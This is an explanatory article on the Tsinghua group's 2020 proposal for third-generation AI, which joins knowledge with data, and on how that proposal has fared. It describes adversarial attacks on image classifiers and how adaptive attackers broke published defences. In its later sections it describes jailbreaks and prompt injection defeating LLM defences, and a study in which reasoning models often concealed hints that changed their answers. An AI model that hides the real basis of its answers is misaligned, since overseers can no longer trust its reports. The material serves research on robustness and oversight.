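# Third-generation AI: the Tsinghua proposal for secure, trustworthy and explainable AI

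## Two earlier kinds of AI and the case against relying on either, 1956–2020

Third-generation artificial intelligence is a proposed kind of AI that would combine reasoning from knowledge with learning from data. Zhang, Zhu and Su, three computer scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gave it the name. In *Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence* (2020), they argued that each of the field's two established approaches imitates only one side of the human mind, and that neither can become robust and explainable alone. The paper appeared online in Chinese on 22 September 2020, in *Scientia Sinica Informationis* (volume 50, issue 9, pages 1281–1302). An English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*, followed in *Science China Information Sciences* in 2023 (volume 66, article 121101).

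Robustness is a system's ability to keep working correctly when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately altered. Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a system gave its output. The three authors hoped that achieving both would let them develop technology that is trustworthy, reliable, extensible and *anquan* (安全), a word that covers both safety (no accidental harm) and security (protection from attack). The paper's English abstract uses "safe", but in the body of the Chinese text the word appears mostly in discussions of attackers and deception.

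### Symbolic AI and Deep Blue

The older approach goes back to the Dartmouth summer project of 1956, which is regarded as the birth of the field. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and others conjectured in the project proposal that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later made the idea more definite by describing a machine that holds a set of symbols and rules for combining them. The rules operate only on the form of the symbols, which get their meaning from a systematic interpretation that ties them to objects and situations. Zhang and colleagues call this tradition first-generation AI, or knowledge-driven AI.

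AI's founders first looked for general methods of reasoning, such as trial and error or splitting a problem into parts. These methods worked in toy settings like stacking blocks and playing tic-tac-toe, but the field slumped in the early 1970s. Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford then argued that expertise in a particular domain matters more than general methods. He and others built "expert systems" on that principle. DENDRAL worked out the structure of organic molecules, and MYCIN diagnosed blood infections and prescribed antibiotics.

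Zhang and colleagues say the approach reached large scale only with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. They attribute its success to knowledge, algorithms and computing power. The knowledge came from 700,000 recorded games and a large stock of endgames. Chess masters added more by playing against the machine while its builders tuned about 6,000 parameters in the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. The main algorithm was alpha-beta search, in which the program follows moves and replies several steps ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and skips any branch that cannot change its choice. The hardware let it examine 200 million positions a second.

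IBM's engineers give slightly different numbers. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) count more than 8,000 features in the 1997 evaluation function and about 6,400 in the machine that lost to Kasparov in 1996. They put the average speed during the 1997 match at 126 million positions a second, with rates near 200 million in quiet positions. These differences don't weaken the Tsinghua argument, and the engineers' account of where the knowledge came from tends to support it. The team added features to address specific problems it noticed in the 1996 games and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. It then built the function into silicon, after which it could not add more. However, Deep Blue computed its preferences among opening moves automatically from the 700,000 games, which looks much like learning from data, so the generations are less distinct than their labels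 suggest.

Zhang and colleagues value symbols because simple ones combine into complex ones. Each symbol has a meaning, so a person can read the machine's reasoning. A program that starts from background knowledge also has fewer hypotheses to search through, so it can learn from few examples and apply what it learns to new tasks more easily.

Symbolic AI also has clear limits, according to the Tsinghua proposal. It can handle well-structured problems when all the relevant information is available. Chess is the easiest kind of game in that respect, because both players see the whole board, but people mostly make decisions without complete information. Engineers also have to extract knowledge from text and images largely by hand. Real intelligence needs common sense as well, and there is so much of it that the proposal compares building a usable store to a Manhattan Project for AI.

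### Deep learning and its three assumptions

In the Tsinghua proposal, second-generation AI is data-driven AI built from neural networks. Its prototype was Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron, a unit that adds up weighted inputs and switches on when the total passes a threshold. Minsky and a co-author showed in 1969 that perceptrons could solve only a narrow class of problems, and according to the proposal, their criticism set the approach back more than ten years. Better training algorithms and networks with many layers eventually led to deep learning.

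Zhang and colleagues describe learning from labelled examples as the choice of a function. Let x be an input, say a photograph, and y its correct label. The network's structure fixes a family F of candidate functions, one for each setting of its adjustable numbers. A loss function ℓ measures how far a prediction f(x) falls from y. Training looks for the candidate with the smallest average loss:

f* = arg min E[ℓ(f(x), y)], over all f in F.

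They then state three assumptions under which f* converges on the true relation between inputs and labels as the samples increase:

- The choice of loss function and of candidate family (in effect, the network's design) does not depend on the data.
- The number of samples is very large, tending to infinity.
- The samples are complete and free of noise.

They regard a deep network's ability to approximate any function as a theoretical justification for the method wherever good data are plentiful. However, this justification applies only to average performance. A function can have a tiny average loss and still be badly wrong on inputs that almost never appear in the data, which matters for the failures described below.

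The Tsinghua proposal cites ImageNet, a library of 14 million labelled photographs in about 20,000 categories, as evidence of success. It says that machine error there ran as high as 50% in 2011 and that Microsoft had cut it to 3.57% by 2015, compared with 5.1% for people. These error rates come from a contest that used only 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million pictures, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, and that counted an answer as wrong only when the correct label was missing from the program's five best guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports an error of 25.8% for the best 2011 entry and 50.5% for the weakest. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), by He, Zhang and colleagues, reports the 3.57% error for several networks combined.

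The human figure comes from a sample of 1,500 pictures, and many of the human errors came from fine distinctions or from not knowing that a category existed. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a machine error of 4.94% some months before the Microsoft result that the Tsinghua proposal cites, and it explicitly cautions that this does not make machine vision better than human vision in general. Even so, the drop in machine error from 25.8% to 3.57% in four years is very large.

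The other prominent success was in Go, where the best programs before 2015 had reached only the level of a strong amateur. In March 2016 Google's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Zhang and colleagues were struck by how little expertise such systems needed. The systems took raw pixels, sound waves or board positions as input and relied on data, algorithms and computing power.

### Two failures

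They date the discovery of deep learning's defects to 2014 and illustrate them with two cases from their own group. Both involve adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to cause a model to make a mistake.

In one experiment, the Inception v3 network correctly labelled a photograph of the Alps with 94.39% confidence. After researchers added a faint layer of computed noise, the picture looked the same to a person, but the network labelled it a dog with 99.99% confidence.

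A single photograph shows that such errors exist, but not how common they are. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (Dong, Bao and colleagues, 2019) reports that another network, VGG-16, put the right label first for 68% of ordinary ImageNet test pictures but for under 9% of altered ones. High confidence and good average accuracy evidently do not protect a system against someone who wants it to fail.

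The other case is a neuron in VGG-16, number 147 in a late layer, which responds most strongly to a patch of a bird's head. Zhang and colleagues report that it also responds strongly to pictures of people, beer bottles and horses, which the network then classifies as birds. They attribute this to fragments in those pictures that resemble the bird's head. They conclude that the network has learned to detect a recurring image fragment and has no stable concept of a bird.

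The original experiment supports a narrower claim. In an earlier paper with the same title, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) made 500,000 altered pictures and examined the ones that activated each neuron most strongly. The unrelated objects that activated neuron 147 were all in altered pictures, most of which the network misclassified as birds. These looked quite unlike the real pictures that activated the same neuron. Altered pictures of actual birds did not activate it, though the neuron did detect bird heads in ordinary photographs. The bird case therefore shows, inside the network, the same weakness as the Alps case, and the two should not be counted separately.

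Dong and colleagues found that about 35% of the neurons they tested in VGG-16 matched a recognisable kind of object on real pictures, but only 6% did on altered ones. This weakens the case for a popular way of explaining networks, which is to cite a neuron that appears to stand for something like "bird head" as the reason for the output. An explanation that holds only while nobody interferes with the input is weak, which is why the Tsinghua group treats robustness and explainability as a single problem.

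### Does missing knowledge explain the failures?

Zhang and colleagues use learning theory to explain the fragility. Real data are always incomplete and noisy, so the third assumption fails. The choice of network then matters a great deal, because one that is too simple misses the pattern and one that is too complex fits the noise. The network also works in a feature space, where lists of numbers stand for images, while people reason in a semantic space of concepts and draw on background knowledge. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose combining knowledge with data, algorithms and computing power, through three designs that link the two spaces in different ways.

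*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) found that the patterns that fool a network can carry useful information about real pictures. If noise and poor data were the main cause, those patterns should be accidents that carry no such information.

A feature here is any measurable property of an input. For a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label on average, so that E[y·f(x)] is above zero. It is robustly useful if this correlation stays above zero even after the worst small change that an adversary is allowed to make to x. A furry texture may be robustly useful. Other patterns predict the label well but flip under a tiny change, and they look like noise to people. Training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour ears and tails over these fragile patterns.

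To show that such patterns exist, they took CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, altered each picture so that a standard network misclassified it, and relabelled it with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the whole collection now looked mislabelled. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. When they had picked the wrong classes at random, the network scored 63.3%, compared with about 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, they gave all the pictures in a class the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from visible shapes would lower its score. It still scored 43.7%. In both versions, the only information that could help the network on the test was in the changes that people cannot see.

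This is a problem for the Tsinghua diagnosis, because the invisible patterns are real features of the data and would still be useful to a network even if all three assumptions held. More samples or cleaner ones would not remove them. The work of Ilyas and colleagues came out more than a year before the Chinese paper, but neither the Chinese nor the English version cites it.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes their account, and Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, find that it covers only some cases. They checked whether an altered picture also fooled copies of the same network trained from different random starting points. When the alterations were very slight, a sizeable share of the pictures fooled only the network under attack, which suggests a flaw specific to that network. When they made pictures of this kind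 on purpose, about 86% were labelled correctly again after routine changes such as a flip, a crop or a small rotation. Stronger attacks mostly exploited patterns the networks shared. Something like the accident theory therefore still explains part of the problem.

Oddly, Ilyas and colleagues end up close to the inference that the networks lack knowledge. They conclude that robust and interpretable models "will require explicitly encoding *human priors* into the training process". But a prior can be very modest. Dong and colleagues trained VGG-16 on altered pictures with their correct labels, and pushed it to represent each altered picture much like its original. Accuracy on altered pictures rose from 8.6% to 25.6%, while accuracy on ordinary ones fell from 68% to 63%. The researchers had supplied one piece of human judgement, that a slight change to a picture does not change what it shows,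 and had told the network nothing about heads or wings.

The failures show that accuracy on data is the wrong target, or at least an incomplete one, and that people have to supply something more. But they do not show that the missing ingredient is symbolic knowledge of the kind used in expert systems. A network that still misreads three in four altered pictures has plenty of room to improve, and richer knowledge might help, but the evidence for that has to come from systems that use it.

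### Earlier statements of the idea

Zhang had been working towards this position for some years. In 2017 he published a three-page article in Chinese on "artificial intelligence in the post-deep learning era". The 2020 paper cites it for the claim that the main obstacle to understanding a machine's decisions is the gap between its feature space and the human semantic space. Zhuang, Wu and Chen (2017) made a similar proposal in *Challenges and opportunities*, a January 2017 paper from Zhejiang University in China. They proposed combining data-driven learning with human common sense and intuition, which they expected would make AI explainable, more robust and more general.

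By July 2020, around the time the three authors submitted their paper, Zhang was putting the case to a general audience. In an interview for the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he told Zhou Zhimin (周智敏) of Kankan News that deep learning was "very unsafe, very easily deceived, very easily attacked" (translated from the Chinese). The word for "unsafe" was *bu anquan*, and he plainly meant security. He also complained that a system trained to recognise animals must start from scratch on other objects. He said the next step had to be adding knowledge to deep learning, and he called the combination third-generation AI. Kankan News summarised his view that without this step, deep learning had hit its ceiling and AI would struggle to advance outside speech recognition, image recognition and Go.

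## The 2020 proposal: joining knowledge and data

Zhang and colleagues define third-generation AI as AI that uses four elements together: knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power. The definition does not specify how stored facts and learned patterns should influence each other. Zhang and colleagues propose two designs that connect them in different ways, the dual-space model and the single-space model, and then merge the two into a triple-space model.

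### The dual-space model

The dual-space model has a layer of neural networks for perception and a layer of symbols for reasoning. Zhang and colleagues based the model on the brain, where they believe the two kinds of processing merge seamlessly. In their diagram, an arrow marked "raising" leads from the feature space up to the semantic space, and one marked "guiding" leads back down. They expect a machine built this way to approach human intelligence and to be both explainable and robust.

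The proposal's model for the symbolic layer is Watson, the IBM system that beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. Earlier expert systems relied on knowledge entered by hand, but Watson drew on text equal to about 200 million printed pages, including encyclopaedias, dictionaries, news reports and literature. It started with a set of seed documents, collected related web pages, extracted and scored short passages, and merged the results into a larger library. To answer a question, it split the question into parts, searched for possible answers and cut them down to about 100. It gathered evidence on each candidate, allowed for the reliability of the sources, and ranked the candidates by confidence. It used as many as a hundred methods of reasoning in the process.

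Zhang and colleagues mainly want to keep Watson's way of handling uncertainty. Watson could choose an answer using facts of uneven quality, because several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. But it worked on text and never had to recognise objects such as dogs, so its success is no evidence that the raising step is possible.

That step is meant to solve the symbol grounding problem of how a machine's symbols can get their meaning from its own perception and action rather than from its programmers. In a traditional program, the symbol DOG is a token that appears in certain rules, and only the programmers know what it stands for. Zhang and colleagues call this "parasitic semantics". People have "intrinsic semantics" because, apart from a few inborn concepts, they learn what things are through their senses, often while handling those things.

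Zhang and colleagues think deep learning should have filled this gap, but that so far it has produced only "sensation" and not "perception". Networks detect fragments, such as a patch of a bird's head, but do not combine them into objects. Zhang and colleagues want to use knowledge to guide networks towards meaningful parts, such as a dog's legs, head and tail, so that the symbol can be based on a stable combination of parts.

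Their main example of progress is Triple-GAN, a system from their own group that learns from few labels. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Triple Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained three networks together. The generator receives a label and draws a picture to match it. The classifier receives a real picture and supplies a label. The discriminator receives pairs of pictures and labels and tries to tell the real pairs from those the other two networks produced. The design uses the fact that the joint probability of a picture x and a label y factors in two ways:

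p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y).

The classifier estimates p(y|x) and the generator estimates p(x|y). Li and colleagues proved that, under idealised assumptions, training reaches equilibrium only when both match the real data. Earlier systems used one network both to spot fakes and to assign labels, but these jobs conflict. A network that spots fakes should reject even a perfect fake some of the time, while a classifier should label it with confidence.

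With labels for only 1,000 pictures of house numbers, Triple-GAN had an error rate of 5.77%, compared with 7.3% for the best earlier system of the same family. The classifier trained alone had an error rate above 10%, so the other two networks helped. The gain was largest where labels were scarcest. With 20 labelled handwritten digits, the error rate was 4.81%, compared with 16.77% for an earlier system. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, however, the full system's error rate of 16.99% was only slightly better than the 17.7% of a classifier on its own. A longer follow-up, *Triple Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), reports substantial gains over other methods on more than ten benchmarks.

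So learning to draw an object can help a machine recognise it. Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the generator acquires prior knowledge of the object, and that this knowledge is the intrinsic meaning of the object's symbol. But people still chose the classes and supplied the labels, and no component of the system corresponds to a leg or a tail. Li and colleagues measured errors on ordinary pictures, so their results do not show whether the classifier resists altered ones.

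Another experiment from the group got a little closer to symbols. The researchers trained a six-layer network on images of people, cars, elephants and birds against simple backgrounds, keeping most of its units inactive so that it had to select the most representative features. Units in the last layer came to respond to the outline of a face, a car, an elephant or a bird. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the network captures whole objects but not their parts, and falls short of symbols.

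According to the 2020 proposal, some common-sense concepts, such as eating and sleeping, have to be learned through experience, not by looking. For these it suggests reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A Go program surpassed the best human players in this way by playing only against itself. But the proposal notes that Go is an easy case because, like chess, it hides no information, its rules are explicit, and new games are easy to generate. Performance often drops sharply when information is incomplete or data are scarce. The proposal also lists the efficient use of domain knowledge in reinforcement learning as an unsolved problem, and offers no solution at this point.

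### The single-space model

The single-space model turns knowledge into vectors, or lists of numbers, and does all its processing in an improved neural network, with no separate symbolic layer. Its appeal is speed, because computers handle vectors far more efficiently than logical rules.

Words are the simplest case. In the skip-gram method, which Zhang and colleagues use as their example, each word w has a vector v_w and each possible neighbour c has a vector v_c. The model gives the probability of finding c near w as

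p(c|w) = exp(v_c · v_w) / Σ exp(v_c′ · v_w),

where the sum runs over all candidate neighbours c′. Training adjusts the vectors until the pairs that actually occur in a large body of text become as probable as possible. "Doctor" and "nurse" both appear near "hospital" and "patient", so their vectors end up close together. Zhang and colleagues call the result a quasi-semantic space, because closeness in it reflects similarity of meaning. They also admit that words lose a lot of meaning in the conversion. "Hot" and "cold" appear in similar company too, which gives some idea of the loss.

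Features from pictures have the opposite trouble, in that they carry too little meaning to begin with. One remedy is to add an explainability term to the training objective:

total loss = task loss + λ × (mismatch between the network's features and human-readable topics).

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Semantic Information*, tried this on a network that writes captions for videos. They had 1,970 YouTube clips with around 40 human descriptions each. A statistical method sorted the words in the descriptions into 100 topics, one of which included "dog", "tail", "barking" and "wagging". For each clip, they used a string of 100 ones and zeros to record which topics occurred. The network had to both write a good caption and develop internal features from which a small additional network could predict the string.

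The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes a mismatch. At zero, the topics have no effect. If λ is too large, training can favor matching the topics over writing good captions. Dong and colleagues chose 0.1, which performed best on a separate set of clips. The score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human descriptions, rose from 0.416 to 0.446, while a second measure barely changed. At least in this task, more readable features did not make the captions worse.

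To find the neuron that mattered most for a topic, the researchers switched neurons off one at a time and looked for the largest drop in the network's prediction of that topic. This gave users a way to correct mistakes. When a caption missed a polar bear, a person supplied the missing topic, and the program strengthened the matching neurons and adjusted the network. The researchers made such corrections using the first halves of 20 badly captioned videos, and the captions for the second halves improved in 17 cases. This is an easy test, because the two halves of a video tend to look alike. Still, the method puts an explanation to practical use, because someone who knew nothing about neural networks could correct one. The topic neurons might not keep their meaning under attack, since few neurons in VGG-16 kept a recognisable meaning on altered pictures.

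A list of topics is a thin sort of knowledge, and for rules Zhang and colleagues turn to regularised Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which is the degree of belief in each hypothesis before the data arrive. It multiplies each prior by the probability of the data under that hypothesis and rescales the results to get the posterior, or updated belief. Knowledge usually enters through the prior, and much of it is hard to express that way. Zhu, Chen and Xing (2012), in *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs*, instead apply it directly to the updated belief:

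choose q to minimise KL(q ‖ posterior) + Ω(q).

Here q is the final distribution of belief, KL measures how far q departs from the ordinary posterior, and Ω is a penalty for breaking a rule. With no penalty, q equals the ordinary posterior.

Suppose the data give hypotheses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An expert requires B and C, which obey some rule, to have a combined probability of at least 0.6. The nearest distribution that meets this requirement gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.36 and 0.24. This lowers the probability of A but keeps the three-to-two ratio of B to C from the data. The method also allows soft rules, which strong data can override at a penalty, because experts are sometimes wrong.

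This is the proposal's clearest mechanism for joining knowledge to data. But the two systems Zhu and colleagues built with it used the extra term to separate classes by a wide margin, not to encode facts about the world. Zhang and colleagues cite later work from the group on logical rules. That work still needs a source of rules, and the difficulty of collecting rules held expert systems back.

### Two defences and their defeat

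Zhang and colleagues present two of their group's defences against adversarial examples as ways to make deep learning more robust. One is a denoiser, a network that cleans a picture before the classifier receives it. Ordinary denoisers work poorly here because the little noise they leave behind grows as it passes through the classifier's layers. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) therefore trained their denoiser so that the classifier's later layers respond to a cleaned picture as they do to the original picture before the attack.

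The defence raised accuracy on slightly altered ImageNet pictures from 14.5% to 75.2%, close to the 76.2% on clean pictures. A version of it placed first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition. But Liao and colleagues note in a footnote that these attacks were "oblivious", meaning the attacker did not know about the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the denoiser against an attacker who did know about it, and accuracy fell to 0%. They argue that any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defence, so success against an oblivious one has little practical value.

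The other defence, adaptive diversity promoting training, averages the outputs of a group of networks, called an ensemble. An alteration that causes an error in one network often causes errors in similar ones. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore trained the networks to agree on the right answer but differ in their predictions for the wrong ones.

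Take two networks and a picture of a dog, with "cat" and "fox" as the wrong classes. Suppose the first network gives dog 0.72, cat 0.16 and fox 0.12. Drop the right answer and rescale the rest to length one, and the result is the vector (0.8, 0.6). If the second network swaps the figures for cat and fox, its vector is (0.6, 0.8). For two unit vectors u and v, the diversity score is the determinant

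det [[1, u·v], [u·v, 1]] = 1 − (u·v)².

Here u·v is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the score is 1 − 0.9216 = 0.0784. If one network assigns all its remaining probability to cat and the other assigns it all to fox, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the score is 1, the maximum. Identical vectors score 0. The score is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span.

Training rewards the logarithm of this score, which is 0 at full diversity, about −2.5 in the middle case, and falls without limit as the vectors become identical. A second term rewards the ensemble for spreading some probability over the wrong classes. Pang and colleagues proved that without this second term, the diversity reward has no effect on the best solution, because the networks would give the right answer a probability of 1. They hoped that an attacker who altered the picture to make the networks answer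 "cat" would change one network's answer but not the others'.

With three networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy under one standard attack rose from 23.4% to 48.4%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures improved slightly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then attacked the same trained ensemble with alterations of the same size and reduced its accuracy from 48.4% to 0%. They found that the original attacks had stopped too early to find the networks' weak points. The diversity reward therefore failed as a defence on its own, but the 0% result does not cover Pang and colleagues' combination of their method with adversarial training, which means training on altered pictures with the correct labels. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences and circumvented all of them.

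Zhang and colleagues concede that most defences are empirical and that later attacks soon break many of them. Yet they describe the denoiser's effect as "very good" (translated from the Chinese) and do not mention Athalye and Carlini's work, which had appeared more than two years earlier. The reference list of the 2023 English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*, includes Tramèr and colleagues and the papers on both defences, but still omits Athalye and Carlini.

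They blame the failures on deep learning itself, which fits functions without understanding the problem, and again propose knowledge as the remedy. The defeats are compatible with that diagnosis, since neither defence contained any symbolic knowledge, but they also remove the proposal's best experimental evidence that its authors knew how to make a network robust. Adversarial training, which also uses no symbolic knowledge, has held up somewhat better. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes it as poor in performance but among the few defences to keep any advantage under this kind of testing.

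### The triple-space model

The final design connects three spaces: the feature space of pictures and sound, the quasi-semantic space of word vectors, and the semantic space of discrete symbols. Information moves up from sensory features towards symbols and back down. Zhang and colleagues chose this combination because they were unsure of both routes.

The dual-space route imitates the brain, but scientists know little about how it works. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the meanings a machine learned by interacting with its environment would be the same as human ones, or whether such a machine could be conscious. The single-space route makes full use of computing power, but deep learning has basic flaws, and nobody knew to what extent better algorithms could reduce them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the best strategy was to pursue both routes at once.

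That is a sensible way to divide research effort, but it is a weaker argument for a particular machine, because uncertainty about two designs is no reason to expect their combination to work. Zhang and colleagues provide a diagram of the triple-space model but no training objective or experiment. They tested mixing text and pictures in a single vector space only once, on textbook questions, and the results were weak.

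### Fooled perception

The case for the dual-space model depends on the claim that turning sensations into symbols makes a machine robust, but those symbols still come from a neural network. If the network classifies the altered photograph of the Alps as a dog, the symbolic layer receives DOG and reasons correctly from that label: dogs are animals, animals may move, so slow down. The explanation would be wrong even though a person could follow every step. Watson's method of weighing uncertain evidence would not necessarily help, because the network gave the wrong label with near certainty.

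Zhang and colleagues could answer that their machine would recognise parts. An attacker would then have to produce a false head, false legs and a false tail in a plausible arrangement, and the machine could use background knowledge to reject a dog the size of a mountain. If an attack fooled each of three part detectors one time in ten, and the failures were independent, it would fool all three once in a thousand attempts. But an attacker can look for a single alteration that fools all three, and then the failures are no longer independent.

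One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied comes close to testing this reply. Its designers trained several networks to answer different yes-or-no questions about a picture, then compared the string of answers with a codeword for each class. A few wrong answers should not have mattered, because the string would still be closest to the right codeword. The designers reported 57% accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 pictures. Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to under 5% by attacking the whole system, so the discrete check on top of the networks gave little protection.

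The comparison is imperfect because the codewords were arbitrary, whereas legs and tails have a real structure that knowledge can describe and that may be harder to forge. A symbolic layer also has a real advantage when it can draw on evidence outside the attacked picture, such as a map or a second sensor. If it has only the picture, robustness depends on whether the network finds the true parts. This is the raising step, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they had only begun to solve.

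## What happened to the idea in China as language models advanced, 2021–2026

### Textbook questions, then and now

The 2020 paper's experiment on textbook questions gives a baseline for testing its forecast. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the program received a passage on the movement of tectonic plates, a diagram, and the question of how many types of layers lie below the continental crust. It turned the words into vectors with skip-gram and the diagram into vectors with an image network. It then used keywords from the question and the passage to find the relevant region of the diagram, combined the two sets of vectors, and picked whichever of the answers "1", "2" and "3" lay closest to the result. Zhang and colleagues said that the state of the art on such multiple-choice questions was "only slightly better than random guessing" (translated from the Chinese).

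*MMMU* (2023), by Yue, Ni and colleagues, contains 11,500 mostly multiple-choice questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks that require reading pictures as well as text. The best systems of 2023 scored 56% to 59%. In August 2025, OpenAI reported 84.2% for GPT-5, within the range of 76.2% to 88.6% for people tested on the same benchmark. Models have improved since then.

Zhang and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2020 paper that no single paradigm could reach true human intelligence. One reading of the scores is that neural networks did what the researchers had doubted they could do. Developers made the networks larger and trained them on far more text and pictures, without first having to solve symbol grounding. Multiple-choice questions are a narrow measure of human intelligence, but Zhang and colleagues chose them to show how far behind the machines were.

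Zhang now describes large models differently. On 20 September 2026, aged about 91, he told students at his old school in Fuzhou that large models are not merely big data but a combination of knowledge and data, according to a paraphrase by Zhang Liqing (张立庆, 2026) of the Fujian news site Southeast Net. He also said that third-generation AI must combine knowledge and data, so his description comes close to counting language models as a success for his programme.

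The 2020 paper gives some support to the idea that language models use knowledge because they learn from a great deal of human text. Its diagram of the dual-space model labels text as the source of knowledge, and its favourite example, Watson, got most of its knowledge from documents. But the paper treated neural machine translation, which also learns from sentences people wrote, as ordinary deep learning. It called such systems hard to explain, fragile and prone to serious errors, and recommended adding linguistic knowledge to them. If learning from human text is enough to count as using knowledge, those systems already qualified in 2020 and the recommendation was unnecessary. The forecast holds under this looser definition, but it then predicts very little.

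A better defence of the paper is that leading systems now combine the network with tools that handle discrete symbols, such as document search, programs and formal checkers. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step against fixed rules, followed the next day. OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). A network that proposes answers and a symbolic system that checks them look something like the dual-space model.

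However, the network found the proof before Lean checked it. The symbolic part gave people a reason to trust the result but, as far as the dates show, did not supply the idea. This fits the paper's goal of trustworthy AI much better than its claim about intelligence. This kind of checking also depends on mathematics having an exact language. Nobody can state "this is a photograph of a mountain" in a form that a proof checker could test against the pixels.

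So the strong claim about capability has fared badly. The claim that networks alone would remain fragile and hard to explain has fared better.

### The weaknesses that remain

Language models brought new kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads, such as a web page. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve recent defences against these attacks. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but when the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Carlini and Tramèr, who had helped break the Tsinghua group's image defences years earlier, both worked on the study. They found much the same error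 in the newer work, where designers had tested their defences against attackers who did not adapt.

Many models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language, but that doesn't make them fully explainable. A person can follow the reasoning easily and still not learn why the model chose its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

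Both studies used models that are old by the standards of late 2026, so their exact rates may not apply to current ones. They support the 2020 diagnosis that robustness and explainability do not come automatically with accuracy. Neither study tested whether explicit symbolic knowledge would help, so they are not evidence for or against the proposed remedy.

### Zhang's public case after 2020

In 2021 Zhang called for safe, reliable and credible AI built on knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power, essentially the paper's argument. He went further in a speech at the 2022 Wuzhen Internet Conference. People had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines' intelligence approached or passed their own, he said, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." The newsletter Logogram quotes the speech in *What do Chinese scientists think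 about risks from AI?*, a survey of three prominent researchers.

He was talking about how hard neural networks are to control, and his remark makes most sense as a description of the failures in the 2020 paper. On this reading, loss of control is already an engineering problem, because an engineer who cannot predict when a network will call a mountain a dog does not fully control it, even though the network has no plans of its own.

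In the same speech Zhang distinguished deliberate misuse (*lanyong*, 滥用) from accidents (*wuyong*, 误用). He thought misuse called for mandatory governance through law and public opinion. For accidents he recommended rigorous evaluation, supervision throughout research, development and use, and preparations for repairing the damage. He dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons, but he thought fraud with deepfakes (convincing fake recordings of real people) was already a serious problem.

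The distinction is useful, but adversarial examples do not fit fully on either side of it. The attacker acts deliberately, while the system's owner sees a malfunction. Laws against fraud might deter the attacker without making the network less fragile, and an evaluation that covers only accidental errors would miss the attack. This overlap is also why *anquan* is hard to translate in Zhang's writing.

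By 2023 he was calling for thorough evaluations and predictions during the design of autonomous systems, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. These measures don't depend on third-generation AI and would be just as sensible if the technical programme failed. A regulator could require testing, supervision and a repair plan for any system, including a pure neural network.

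At Zhang Bo's 2026 talk at the school, a student asked how to balance governance with innovation. Zhang answered that China must put development first, because it could govern AI only if it mastered the technology. Zhang Liqing also reports him saying that language models can "only talk, not do" (translated from the Chinese) and need action added to them. He described two approaches. One joins language, vision and action directly, and the other generates a model of the world from video, then adds language and action.

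The remark continues the 2020 paper's view that some concepts, such as eating and sleeping, have to come from experience. It is too sweeping as a description of language models in 2026, which already write and run software and operate other programs. It makes more sense as a comment on physical action, and Zhang went on to warn against building robots that only perform somersaults.

### RealAI

Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI (瑞莱智慧), which sells technology for safeguarding AI systems. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that this gives him some incentive to stress safety and security problems.

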